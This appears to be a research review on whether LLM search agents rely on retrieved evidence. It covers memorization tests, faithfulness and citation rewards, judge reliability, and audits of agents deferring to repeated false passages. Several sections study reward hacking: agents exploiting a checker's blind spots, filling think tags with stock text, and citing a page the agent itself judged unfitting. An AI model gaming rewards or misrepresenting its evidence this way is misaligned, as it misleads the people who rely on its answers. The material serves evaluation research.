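A wrong answer with a well-supported summary therefore earns 0.67 more than a right answer with one unsupported claim. Accuracy was still slightly higher than with the outcome reward, although this difference could have encouraged the agent to write safe summaries and neglect the answer.

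Without the gate, the second trajectory would earn 0.94, less than the supported one but well above 0. The fabrication rate was 12.8% when the researchers removed only the gate, and went back up to 28.5% when they also removed the faithfulness term. Raising the weight on faithfulness from 0.5 to 1 improved evidence completeness to 86.2 but lowered accuracy to 74.1%, and the agent began to hedge.

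The gate checks whether the claims follow from their citations, but not whether the answer follows from the claims. An agent could therefore answer from memory, copy one accurate sentence from a guideline into its summary, and pass. The trained agent probably doesn't do this often, since its summaries cover much of what the physicians listed. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce only that the citations support the claims, not that the evidence influenced the decision.

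### How far to trust the automated checks

The agent trains against DeBERTa, which flagged 84.2% of unsupported claims in a test on 200 labelled pairs and missed about one in six. Over 1,000 training steps, the agent could learn which kinds of unsupported claim DeBERTa tends to miss.

The researchers looked for three such tricks: queries that already contain the answer, vague claims, and copied evidence. They found little sign of the first two. The gated agent's wording overlapped more with its sources than the outcome-only agent's did (0.34 versus 0.26, where 1 means identical text), but this is well short of copying.

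The evaluation used a different model, GPT-5.5, so the agent couldn't get a good score just by exploiting DeBERTa's weaknesses. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave fabrication rates similar to GPT-5.5's, at 32.5% for the outcome-only agent and 5.2% for the gated one. The judges could still miss the same errors, such as an important caveat left out of a summary.

As a more independent check, physicians reviewed 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. They found 29.9% of the outcome-only agent's claims unsupported, compared with 5.2% of the gated agent's. These percentages are oddly close to the overall rates, given that the sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged and left out claims without citations. The check is good evidence of a large gap between the two agents, but not of its exact size.

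### Running the agent without search

The simplest way to look for remembered answers is to block the search engine, ask the trained agent each question several times, and record how often it is right. If it is usually right without search, a correct answer with search is little evidence that it did research.

Tang and colleagues found that training changes which questions a model can answer from memory, so this test should use the trained agent rather than the model it started from.

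The test can't establish whether the answer in a particular trajectory came from memory, because an agent that can answer from memory may still have read the documents and relied on them. The test can also miss memorized answers, because an agent that always searches in training may perform unusually badly without search. Lucky guesses inflate the results when there are few possible answers.

*Search-G1* tries to estimate whether the agent could have answered without search and whether it relied on what it found, so that equally correct trajectories can receive different credit. It takes two readings from the model, one from the prompt and one from the answer, and calibrates them with interventions.

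### Recording when the answer first appears

Another test, from *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses only the log. It flags a trajectory if the reference answer appears in the model's visible text before it appears in a search result.

In one flagged case, the question describes a Roman conqueror, a naval battle and the death of a legendary queen. The model proposes Cleopatra before searching. It then includes her name in the search query, so the retrieved documents mention her.

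Three annotators checked 200 trajectories without knowing which had been flagged. They found that the model had named the answer before it had supporting evidence in 89 of the 100 flagged trajectories and in 3 of the 100 unflagged ones. If those rates held for a set in which 10.7% of trajectories were flagged, the test would miss about 22% of the true cases, because the unflagged group is much larger.

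The test checks only what the model writes, so a model passes if it remembers the answer but doesn't mention it until the answer appears in a document. The test also wrongly flags a model that states a hypothesis and then checks it properly. Longer searches give the model more chances to guess early.

This check works badly when the question contains the answer, as in "Who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?" Developers could instead apply it to the facts that support the answer. In that trajectory, they would check whether Hoyer's birth date appears in the model's reasoning before it appears in any complete search result.

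### Changing what the documents say

Researchers can directly test whether an agent relies on the evidence by changing that evidence and running the agent again. Chen and colleagues replaced every search result with results for an unrelated question. In a separate run, they replaced the results with a message saying that the search had found nothing relevant.

| 7B agent | Normal results | Irrelevant results | No results |
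|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Gated reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

The outcome-only agent lost 5 points when given irrelevant results, and the gated agent lost almost 17. The exact drops are uncertain because the experiment supposedly used the 800-question set, but the scores in the first column exactly match the averages over the four full benchmarks. Comparing the two agents within the second column avoids this problem, and it shows that the outcome-only agent scored 11 points higher when both had irrelevant results.

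Chen and colleagues conclude that the outcome-only agent was ignoring its evidence, but their result shows only that it could do well without any. An agent that uses relevant evidence, ignores irrelevant documents as it should, and otherwise answers from memory could produce the same scores.

A better test changes the fact itself:

1. Run the agent on the original corpus and keep the questions it answers correctly.
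2. Rewrite every passage that states the relevant fact so that it supports a different, plausible answer.
3. Run the agent again several times, and confirm that it retrieved a rewritten passage.
4. Count how often it gives the new answer, the old answer or something else.

In the baseball example, a researcher could change John William Henry II's birth year from 1949 to 1979, making Hoyer the older man. If the agent retrieves the new date and still answers "John William Henry II", it relied on something other than that date. *EchoSpec* (2026) uses both rewritten and deleted evidence in this way.

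An unchanged answer is sometimes reasonable. If the altered page still described Henry running a business in the early 1980s, the agent would have good reason to doubt the new date. The researcher may also have missed a copy of the original fact elsewhere in the corpus. A changed answer is more informative, but only about that fact and question.

Ma and colleagues turn this kind of test into a training reward. After each search, their agent states whether the results were helpful and cites the ones it will use. If it answers yes, the program degrades the cited evidence and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a reward of 0.6. This makes the agent's judgment of helpfulness sensitive to the evidence, but the agent could still take its final answer from memory, so they add a separate reward for consistency between the answer and the evidence.

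### Asking about invented entities

A model can't remember facts about someone who doesn't exist. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *ReSeek* to build a test set called FictionalHot. They sampled 10% of the questions from the seven usual test sets and had GPT-5 replace the real names with invented ones, so Taylor Swift, for example, became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote Wikipedia-style pages about the invented entities, with new facts to serve as the answers. The researchers added these pages to the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

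Without search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 0.1% of these questions correctly, compared with 40.8% on TriviaQA, so the invented names removed almost all the help from memory. But with one-shot retrieval, the model still scored only 1.2%, compared with 34.9% on NQ.

The score is surprisingly low, because the answers are in the corpus and three of the seven source sets consist mostly of single-fact questions. The retriever may have failed to find the new pages, or the rewritten questions may be much harder than the originals. A low score on this set is therefore weak evidence that an agent ignored its documents. Researchers would also need to check whether the retriever returned the right page.

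A high score on questions about invented entities would show that an agent can use documents, but not that it does so when it could answer from memory. An agent may research the invented Lila Starling carefully because it has no alternative, then answer questions about Taylor Swift from memory. Altering facts about real entities tests whether the agent still uses the documents when it remembers a different answer.

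### Building training questions that resist shortcuts

Developers can also try to prevent the problem by training on questions that a model can't answer from memory or with a lucky search. A question that appears to need many steps may have a much easier solution. Deng and colleagues describe four ways this happens and design their training questions to avoid them.

| Shortcut | Example | How they reduce it |
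|---|---|---|
| One result confirms several clues | A single snippet names a Samoan holding company and matches several of the question's details | Take facts from different sources, or combine separate records into a new fact |
| One clue is enough | A question describes a year by four events, but one search about colour television leads to 1951 | Choose facts that would fit many entities |
| The question contains a distinctive phrase | A quotation leads directly to a union leader | Hide names and replace exact values with vaguer descriptions |
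| The model knows the answer | The model names Cleopatra before searching | Start from obscure entities, preferably without an English Wikipedia page |

The first three shortcuts reduce the number of searches a question really needs. Let $P$ be any set of clues that only one candidate satisfies. For an ideal agent that has no relevant memories and never guesses, the number of searches is at least

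$$\min_P \max\{M(P),\, d(P)\}.$$

$M(P)$ is the fewest searches that can return evidence for every clue in $P$. $d(P)$ is the length of the unavoidable chain of searches in which each query depends on an earlier result. The minimum is taken over every sufficient set of clues, including those the question writer didn't intend to be sufficient. If one clue identifies the answer and one search confirms it, the minimum is 1, however many other clues the question contains.

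To build a question, the FORT pipeline starts with an obscure entity and collects facts about it from sources such as Wikidata, web pages and Google Scholar. It combines some of these facts. For instance, it can use two separate concert records to establish that two artists performed at the same venue. It then writes a question from clues that are each vague but together identify one answer. It might replace the year 1863 with "the second half of the nineteenth century", for example.

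A strong search agent then attempts the draft question. If it succeeds in fewer than 30 searches, the pipeline removes whatever made the question easy. If it fails, the pipeline looks for ambiguity and makes some clues more specific, because vague clues can admit more than one answer. In a manual audit of 50 questions that the agent initially failed and the pipeline later repaired, the share with a unique answer rose from 72% to 90%.

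Deng and colleagues trained on these questions by imitation alone, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher. Their 35-billion-parameter agent scored 83.3% on BrowseComp, up from 62.9% for the starting model. Much of that gain may come from copying a teacher that scored 84.4%. A smaller experiment is more informative about the questions, because it kept the teacher, starting model and number of trajectories (3,000) the same.

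| Training questions | Average searches | Round in which the answer first appears | Model names the answer first | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six other datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 8.7% | 55.7% |
| Six other datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 13.4% | 59.7% |
| Six other datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 16.1% | 60.7% |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 9.2% | 63.9% |

Among the other datasets, trajectories with more searches also had more answers that the model named before finding them, so the number of searches is a poor measure of research. At the same number of searches, FORT had fewer of these cases and led to a score 3.2 points higher. This is a modest gain in accuracy from a single test run, and it doesn't establish that the resulting agent relies more on its documents.

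Removing all six of the pipeline's main safeguards raised the share of early answers from 12.7% to 26.1% and cut the average number of searches from 92 to 31. But when a different model attempted the questions, FORT had a higher rate of early answers (10.7%) than InfoSeek, an easier dataset (2.1%). The model had much less time to guess on InfoSeek, where the answer typically appeared by round 6, compared with round 47 on FORT.

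Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) build the no-search test into question writing in *Dr. Free*, a response to Dr. Zero. In Dr. Zero, one model writes questions and gets a higher reward when they are harder for another model. In their reproductions of Dr. Zero, the question writer wrote more than 80% of its supposedly multi-hop questions without searching, and most of the answers were already in the passage it started from.

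Dr. Free instead rewards a multi-hop question according to

$$g = \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{all passages}) - \max_{b}\,\ell(\text{answer} \mid b),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that a frozen model gives to the answer. The alternatives $b$ are no documents, the starting passage, the results of one search, and each supporting passage alone. Only a positive $g$ earns this part of the reward.

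Suppose the model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.8 with all the passages and at most 0.2 with any alternative. Then $g = \ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. If the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.7 without documents, $g$ falls to about 0.13, and the reward for the question is very small.

The frozen model is the latest version of the agent from the previous round, so the test accounts for what the agent learned in earlier rounds. Across five starting models, agents trained with Dr. Free scored 1.7 to 9.5 points higher on multi-hop questions than those trained with Dr. Zero. But Qian and colleagues still reward the answering agent only for correct answers. If the agent learns a fact during the current round, it can earn the full reward by recalling that fact, and the question writer's reward won't reflect this until the next round.

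## Checking whether retrieved documents support the answer

Blocking the search engine or altering a document helps show whether an agent relied on its evidence, but not whether that evidence supports the answer. An agent can rely completely on a page and still claim more than the page establishes, so researchers also need to compare the answer with what the agent retrieved.

### Three links in a trajectory

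*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) splits a Search-R1 trajectory into three links and scores each one. It calls a link faithful if the later text follows properly from the earlier text.

| Link | What it should establish | How the paper measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought to query | The query seeks information that the agent has just said it needs | A judging model, or an entailment model that decides whether one text follows from another |
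| Document to thought | The reasoning is a valid summary of the new results, or a deduction from them | A judging model decides whether the reasoning "considers" the results |
| Thought to answer | The last think block entails the answer | Mainly a check that the answer's words appear in that block |

The judge's instructions are looser than the definition of the middle link, so reasoning that mentions a passage and then adds an unsupported fact may still count as considering that passage.

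None of these measures directly tests whether the documents entail the final answer. Suppose an agent is asked for the birthplace of the singer behind the fragrance Curious. It writes that it needs the singer's name, searches for it and retrieves a page that credits Britney Spears. In its next think block, it writes that the page names Spears and that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It then gives McComb as its answer. The query follows from the first thought, the second thought uses the page, and the answer appears in the second thought. All three links can pass even though no retrieved document gives Spears's birthplace.

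The measures do catch other faults. In one printed Search-R1 trajectory, the agent is asked what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. The first search returns a passage that names Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of Walter Sachs. The agent writes that the results contain no information about her husband, repeats its query and answers "partner". The only partner in the printed passages is her son. In another trajectory, the agent settles on parapsychology as a genre in its last think block but answers "reality television".

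### What the audit of released agents found

Zhou and colleagues ran the released versions of Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA on NQ and HotpotQA. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the link from documents to thoughts, and the word check to score the link from thoughts to answers.

| Agent | NQ exact match | NQ document to thought | HotpotQA exact match | HotpotQA document to thought | HotpotQA thought to answer |
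|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | 48.0% | 68.5% | 43.3% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1-7B with format reward | 48.8% | 24.1% | 43.6% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch-7B, from base | 39.6% | 70.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| ReSearch-7B, from instruct | 41.5% | 69.2% | 43.5% | 56.7% | 84.6% |
| DeSA-3B | 37.5% | 18.2% | 35.2% | 8.1% | 68.8% |
| DeSA-7B | 46.8% | 25.5% | 42.4% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

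Search-R1 and DeSA-7B are within about a point of each other in accuracy on both sets, but their document-to-thought scores on HotpotQA differ by 40 points. The paper doesn't explain this gap. It can't come from a difference in rewards for reasoning about the retrieved text, because neither Search-R1's training nor either of DeSA's two training stages includes such a reward.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that every agent they tested scores well on the thought-to-query link. This is true of Search-R1, at 93.5% on NQ and 81.7% on HotpotQA, but DeSA-7B scores only 25.6% on HotpotQA. For DeSA-3B, the judging model gives 36.1% and the entailment model 63.6%, so the measurement is uncertain for the DeSA agents.

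An agent can rely on its documents and still get a low document-to-thought score. In Search-R1's experiments, a 7B model trained without a search engine answered about 24% of HotpotQA questions correctly, while DeSA-7B answers 42.4%. Much of that difference almost certainly comes from the documents, although DeSA-7B rarely writes about them. The score measures only whether the visible reasoning shows how the agent used its evidence, which matters to someone who has to check that reasoning.

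### Why a format reward lowered the scores

The format reward described earlier barely changed Search-R1's accuracy on these two sets, but the model's document-to-thought score on NQ fell from 68.5% to 24.1%, and its thought-to-answer score fell from 80.8% to 3.2%.

The traces suggest how this happened. After receiving results, the agent often writes a think block that only restates what it is looking for, such as the name of the first person to win the Nobel Prize in Physics, and then searches again without discussing the documents. It tends to continue until it reaches the search limit, when the program makes it answer. The last think block therefore contains a plan for another search instead of the answer, which explains the 3.2%.

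A format reward depends only on whether the think tags are in the right places, so an agent gets the same reward for writing a stock sentence between them as for a careful summary. The format reward is therefore a plausible cause of the difference between the two agents. However, the comparison covers only one released agent of each kind, and a second pair of training runs might show a smaller difference.

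### Training on the links

VERITAS is the method that Zhou and colleagues propose for making the reasoning more faithful. It adds two of the links to Search-R1's reward:

$$R = r_{\text{EM}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{document-thought}} + 0.02\,r_{\text{thought-answer}}.$$

They left out the thought-to-query link because Search-R1 already scored well on it. With these weights, a wrong answer can receive at most 0.07, so it cannot outscore a right one. Accuracy fell when they raised either weight above 0.05.

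Asking Claude to judge every rollout would be slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller judge to copy it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 examples from Search-R1 trajectories, each with a set of results and the think block that followed. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 24,000 of them. On the other 3,000, the smaller judge agreed with Claude 89.9% of the time. When asked again, Claude agreed with its own earlier labels only 92.0% of the time, so the smaller judge had little room to do better.

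During the first pass through the training questions, only exact match counts. The weights on the new rewards then rise from zero to their full values over the next half pass.

The most accurate version of VERITAS used only the exact-match and document-to-thought rewards, with the distilled judge scoring the latter. The table shows this version with and without the delay.

| Agent, 7B | Average exact match | Average document to thought | 2Wiki exact match | 2Wiki document to thought |
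|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.381 | 0.349 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.413 | 0.190 |
| VERITAS, delayed | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.423 | 0.354 |
| VERITAS, from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 | 0.429 | 0.595 |

The results on individual question sets don't fit well with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that better reasoning produced better answers. NQ had the largest rise in faithfulness, from 0.762 to 0.933, but its exact match rose by less than half a point. About two thirds of the total accuracy gain comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA and the 125 questions of Bamboogle. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the delayed agent's faithfulness barely changed, and the format-reward agent achieved most of the same accuracy gain even though its faithfulness fell.

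Longer training may also have contributed to the improvement. Search-R1's 500 steps cover its training questions about one and a half times, which is when the VERITAS rewards reach full strength. The VERITAS agent presumably trained for longer, and the paper has no run of the same length trained on exact match alone. Three repeats of VERITAS scored 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, so the result is stable, but the repeats don't show what caused it.

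### Did the early reward cause reward hacking?

Without the delay, faithfulness reached 0.766 but exact match was only 0.433. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the agent learns to prioritize satisfying the faithfulness judge over finding the answer.

The agent's total reward is evidence against this, because an agent that had found an exploit should end up with more reward. With a weight of 0.05, the extra 0.069 of faithfulness adds about 0.003 to the reward, while the 0.014 lower exact match score subtracts 0.014. The agent trained from the start therefore earns about 0.471 on the test questions, compared with 0.482 for the delayed agent.

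Their other explanation is more convincing. Early in training, the agent given both rewards from the start stayed closer to the initial model and varied its output less, so it may have settled on one way of answering before trying better ones. The accuracy gap is also small, and more than half of it comes from seven Bamboogle questions. This agent did better than the other on PopQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and it slightly outperformed the Search-R1 baseline.

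An agent could still learn to hack the reward by opening each think block with a sentence about the search results, which would satisfy a judge that checks for signs that it had considered them. Detecting this would require human readers or a judge that played no part in the training. Zhou and colleagues used a separate judge to audit released agents, but they scored the VERITAS agents with the same distilled judge that supplied the reward. The score of 0.766 could therefore reflect better reasoning, better wording or both.

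### Turning a question into single-fact checks

A different approach requires evidence for each condition in the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) do this with Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) in *Chaining the Evidence*. Before training, a language model rewrites each multi-hop question as a list of single facts, with placeholders for the people, places and things the agent has to identify. The model is told not to guess who or what the placeholders stand for.

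One training question asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The clues to the road start with a charity that supports three health organisations and lead through a hospital, a city and a highway. The next table gives a shortened, hypothetical version of the checks for this question, where E0 is the answer. The table also compares the printed responses of two agents, one trained only on final answers and the other with CaRR.

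| Check | Outcome-only agent | CaRR agent |
|---|---|---|
| E1 raises money for three health organisations, including E2 | Names neither | University Hospitals Kingston Foundation, Hotel-Dieu Hospital |
| E2 moved into a former religious college in E3 | Names neither | Hotel-Dieu Hospital, Kingston |
| E3 was once a country's capital | No name | Kingston |
| E4 is an intercity bus depot in E3 | Names neither | Kingston Bus Terminal |
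| E4 gives access to E5, a major highway | No depot | Highway 401 |
| A scenic section of E5 became E6 | Thousand Islands Parkway | Thousand Islands Parkway |
| Oversight of E6 passed to E0 in the early 1970s | St. Lawrence Parks Commission | St. Lawrence Parks Commission |

Both answers are correct. The outcome-only agent identified Ottawa as a possible match for the city but couldn't confirm it, and treated a citation for the road's transfer as sufficient.

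CaRR scores a response in three steps:

1. A judging model extracts the name that the response gives for each placeholder. A check survives only if the response names everything in it.
2. The program collects what the agent saw on the pages it cited, up to a maximum of 20 pages. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each surviving check.
3. Starting from the answer, the program follows shared names from one supported check to the next, and discards any check it can't reach.

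The score is the number of remaining checks divided by the total. In the example, the outcome-only agent can score at most 2/7. If it had named Ottawa and cited a page describing Ottawa as a capital, that check would have support. The third step would still remove that check, because nothing would connect Ottawa to the parkway.

The judge compares each check with the combined text of all the cited pages, not with the citation attached to a particular sentence. A response therefore isn't penalized for putting the right citation in the wrong place. It also isn't penalized for a false statement about something outside the question, because the checks cover only the conditions in the question.

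### Combining the checks with the answer

Zhang and colleagues combine this score with the outcome reward in a version of GRPO that they call C-GRPO:

$$R = 0.7\,R_o + 0.3\,R_o\,\frac{R_r}{\max_j R_{r,j}}.$$

$R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $R_r$ is the share of checks that survive. The denominator is the highest such share among all attempts at the same question. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, while a correct answer gets at least 0.7 even if its citations support nothing. MedAgent-R1's gated reward gives no credit for accuracy in that case.

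The extra term has the most effect when every attempt is correct, because ordinary GRPO provides no training signal for such a group. Suppose one of five correct attempts satisfies all seven checks and the other four satisfy two. Their rewards are 1 and about 0.79, and their advantages are +2 and −0.5, so training makes the shortcut less likely. But if all five attempts satisfy the same two checks, each earns 1 and training does not discourage the shortcut.

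The researchers tested this with 4B and 30B Qwen3 models on the live web. They trained each model by imitation on 832 trajectories, then by reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per trajectory. The next table shows accuracy averaged over BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, XBench-DeepSearch and GAIA, at limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Training | 4B, 64k tokens | 4B, 128k tokens | 30B, 64k tokens | 30B, 128k tokens |
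|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Then GRPO on outcomes | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Then C-GRPO | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

Outcome-only training improved results at the length limit used in training, but at twice that limit the agents did slightly worse than after imitation alone. As training went on, the outcome-only agents made fewer tool calls, while the C-GRPO agents made more after an early drop. This fits the explanation that the outcome reward taught the agents to stop as soon as they had a plausible answer. The length limit probably also contributed, because any training rollout that exceeded it scored 0.

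Zhang and colleagues tested how well three 30B agents supported their correct answers, using BrowseComp questions that all three had solved. The questions had an average of 10.1 conditions to check. On average, the imitation-trained agent supported 4.5 of them with a cited chain of evidence, the outcome-only agent 4.0, and the C-GRPO agent 5.2, or about half.

The ablations used the 4B model with 128,000 tokens. Averaged over the four benchmarks, accuracy fell from 36.6% to 34.3% when the judge no longer had to find a name for every placeholder, and to 31.9% without the connection step. Without the connection step, the agent learned to collect entities that satisfied isolated checks but were unrelated to its answer.

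Rewarding satisfied checks even when the answer was wrong caused the largest drop, to 27.1%, which was below the score of the model trained only by imitation. Early in training, many groups contain few or no correct answers, so a well-cited wrong answer can receive a positive advantage. Setting the weight to 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3 also lowered the average, to 30.8% and 32.4% respectively.

CaRR depends on questions that state the conditions an answer must meet, as these synthetic questions do. The question "Who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*?" would yield only one check, and an open-ended request might yield no useful ones.

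### What accuracy hides

Both methods check the agent's text for signs of support. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead traces how retrieved evidence was used in later queries and the answer. A program turns each trajectory into a graph whose points are the question, the queries and the answer. It draws a line from an earlier query to a later one, or to the answer, when retrieved text supplied information used there. If a name or number in the answer has no source among the results, the program draws a line to the answer from a point marked "prior knowledge".

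Each graph gets a combined score. The score rises when the evidence forms the pattern the question requires and when the question's conditions appear on the path to the answer. It falls when that path depends on prior knowledge. Counting only the conditions on this path matters because, on BrowseComp, counting conditions that appeared anywhere in the search was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

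Sang and colleagues built 1,350 graphs from five agents and examined 100 cases in which the score disagreed with the accuracy of the answer. In 32 of them, the answer was correct but the score was low. In many of these, the agent had searched too much. For example, Tongyi DeepResearch reached one right answer through a series of near-duplicate queries that spread the answer's support thinly. In a smaller group, the agent had taken a shortcut by relying on prior knowledge that happened to be right. An accuracy score would rate both kinds of trajectory the same as one with a well-supported answer.

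Only the second kind lacks evidence, so a low score on its own doesn't prove that an answer is unsupported. The researchers also chose the 100 cases because they were disagreements, so we can't use the 32 to estimate how often correct answers are weakly supported in general.

The other 68 cases had high scores and wrong answers. In one, the agent wrongly linked the clues to the musician Bruno Mars without evidence. It then kept gathering material about him and produced a tidy graph, even though some of the material contradicted the question.

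### Checking one answer, claim by claim

A person or a judging model can combine the useful parts of these methods in a direct check:

1. Write the answer as a full statement, and list the single facts it depends on. Include the conditions in the question that identify the person or thing.
2. For each fact, find the exact text that the agent retrieved. Don't use the agent's notes or summary.
3. Decide from that text alone whether the fact is supported, contradicted or not addressed, without looking at the reference answer.
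4. Check that the facts concern the same people, places and dates, and that together they lead to the answer.
5. Accept the answer only if every fact it needs has support. Don't let several well-supported facts make up for a missing one.

Hiding the reference answer in step 3 matters because a lucky answer looks supported to anyone who knows it is right. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on small artificial tables with one value missing, which the model could look up. A program tried every possible value, and if the answer varied, any definite answer given without the lookup was unsupported. In 64 cases that needed the lookup, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 11 were correct by luck. An accuracy check would have caught only the other 10. Supplying the missing value corrected all 10 and left the 11 lucky answers unchanged. Real documents don't offer a short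 list of possible values, but a reader can still ask whether the missing fact could change the answer.

A successful example from CaRR shows how the procedure works on a real answer. The question describes a spy who once helped a journalist research a novel, and asks for the journalist's nationality. The C-GRPO agent correctly answered "Australian". The verdicts below rely on the agent's account of its sources.

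| Fact | Evidence in the response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nadezhda Ulanovskaya helped Godfrey Blunden research a novel | A review of *The Red Hotel* | Supported |
| Blunden was Australian | The same review | Supported |
| Police in Europe arrested her husband with two Americans | A page about his arrest in Copenhagen | Supported |
| He revealed himself to a group of foreign officers in Asia | A page about meeting an old acquaintance in Shanghai | Not established |
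| Their daughter pleaded not guilty | None | Not addressed |

Zhang and colleagues describe this question as fully solved. However, the agent noticed in its reasoning that the Shanghai page described an acquaintance, not a group of officers, and decided to cite it anyway. The nationality has direct support. The two gaps concern whether Ulanovskaya is the right spy, and they weaken the identification only slightly because several other clues point to her. Under step 5, the answer would still need another search before it passed.

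Judging models make mistakes, and these add up when an answer has many parts. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each fact and its errors are independent, it will wrongly reject at least one of five supported facts about 23% of the time. A single accuracy figure also hides the difference between accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. Suppose a judge flags 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If it flags 15% of an agent's claims, the true share of unsupported claims is

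$$\frac{0.15 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} \approx 0.06,$$

so most of the flags are false alarms.

Estimating these error rates requires human labels, and the published checks are fairly small. For VERITAS, one of the paper's authors labelled 100 examples, and the distilled judge agreed with 91 of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.82. With only 100 examples, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 84% and 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the distilled judge was trained to imitate, agreed with 85 of the same author's labels. That difference is too small to show that the distilled judge is more accurate.

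CaRR's judge was right on 95.1% of 164 checks, but these came from only ten trajectories, and the paper doesn't divide the errors into false acceptances and false rejections. Sang and colleagues had two people label each of 100 graphs and resolved disagreements by going back to the trajectories. Their program's lines matched the human ones with an F1 of 0.86 overall, but only 0.76 for prior-knowledge lines, which matter most for finding unsupported answers.

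The labeled examples for VERITAS and CaRR also came from agents that hadn't yet trained against the judge. As with MedAgent-R1's checker, training could teach an agent to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the judge's error rates could be higher on the finished agent's output. A better check would take new examples from that agent, include claims the judge accepted as well as those it flagged, and have at least two people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

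## Testing the agent on false and misleading search results

Checking an answer against the retrieved documents works only if the documents are true and answer the question asked. To see what agents do when the documents are false or misleading, researchers change the search results but keep the question the same.

Agents respond differently to different kinds of bad results. The table uses a test question from *EchoSpec* that asks when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Wikipedia's page on Flannery identifies that person as William Randolph Hearst, and its page on Hearst gives the year as 1887. The example results are hypothetical except for the false year, 1890, which comes from the test.

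| Kind of result | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A page about another architect | Search again |
| False claim | A page stating that Hearst entered publishing in 1890 | Look for the source of the claim |
| Repeated false claim | Eight pages that all give 1890 in different words | Treat them as one claim and look for its source |
| True answer to a different question | A page stating that Hearst bought a New York newspaper in 1895 | Notice that the page answers something else |

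### Copies of a false claim

In November 2026, *EchoSpec* reported an audit of search agents on 1,114 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The audit used the same corpus and retriever as Search-R1 and allowed agents at most four searches. For each question, the researchers added one to eight short passages that stated the same false answer in different words and gave no evidence for it. They left the true source in the corpus, so the agent could still find it.

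The audit's main measure is deference, the share of questions an agent answers correctly on the original corpus but switches to the false answer once the copies are added. Search-R1's 7B agent switched on 48% of these questions with one copy and 66% with eight. These rates were four to five points higher than those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the audit treats as the agent's base model. A larger model didn't help. With eight copies, the 32B version of Qwen2.5 switched on 63% and the 7B version on 61%.

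The agents followed copies of the correct answer about as often as copies of a false one. Eight copies of the correct answer, likewise given without evidence, raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight copies of the false answer lowered it to 5–9%. Both reduced Search-R1's average number of searches from 2.49 to about 1.9. On the Flannery question, Search-R1 searched once, got three passages giving 1890, and answered "1890" without looking up Hearst.

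### Whether training on final answers makes this worse

The evidence for *EchoSpec*'s conclusion that reinforcement learning amplifies deference is mixed. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly on the original corpus, and Search-R1 about 300. With samples this small, a five-point gap is only about one standard error. The paper's later tests also give somewhat different figures for the same two models, with a gap of 4 points at one copy and 10 at eight.

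A more direct test compares the same model before and after training with an exact-match reward. The researchers did this with three models, using a prompt that allowed the agent to decline. The table shows deference, mostly from a single training run per model.

| Model | One copy | Three copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7% → 42.7% | 67.0% → 69.4% | 62.5% → 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% → 35.2% | 57.2% → 59.5% | 58.8% → 67.7% |
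| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3% → 33.8% | 67.5% → 61.3% | 70.0% → 66.7% |

Training increased deference in five of the nine comparisons and reduced it in four, including all three for Llama. The two largest increases were for the Qwen models with eight copies. The audit is therefore good evidence that training on final answers doesn't teach an agent to resist repeated claims, and weaker evidence that it makes the agent more vulnerable to them.

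### Where the failure lies

The copies take up most of the top results, and the agent stops before it gets past them. The next table covers questions that each agent answered correctly on the original corpus, now with eight false copies. I calculated the last column from the other three.

| Agent, 7B | Retrieved the true source | Deference with the source | Deference without it | Overall deference |
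|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% | 62% |
| After exact-match training | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% | 67% |

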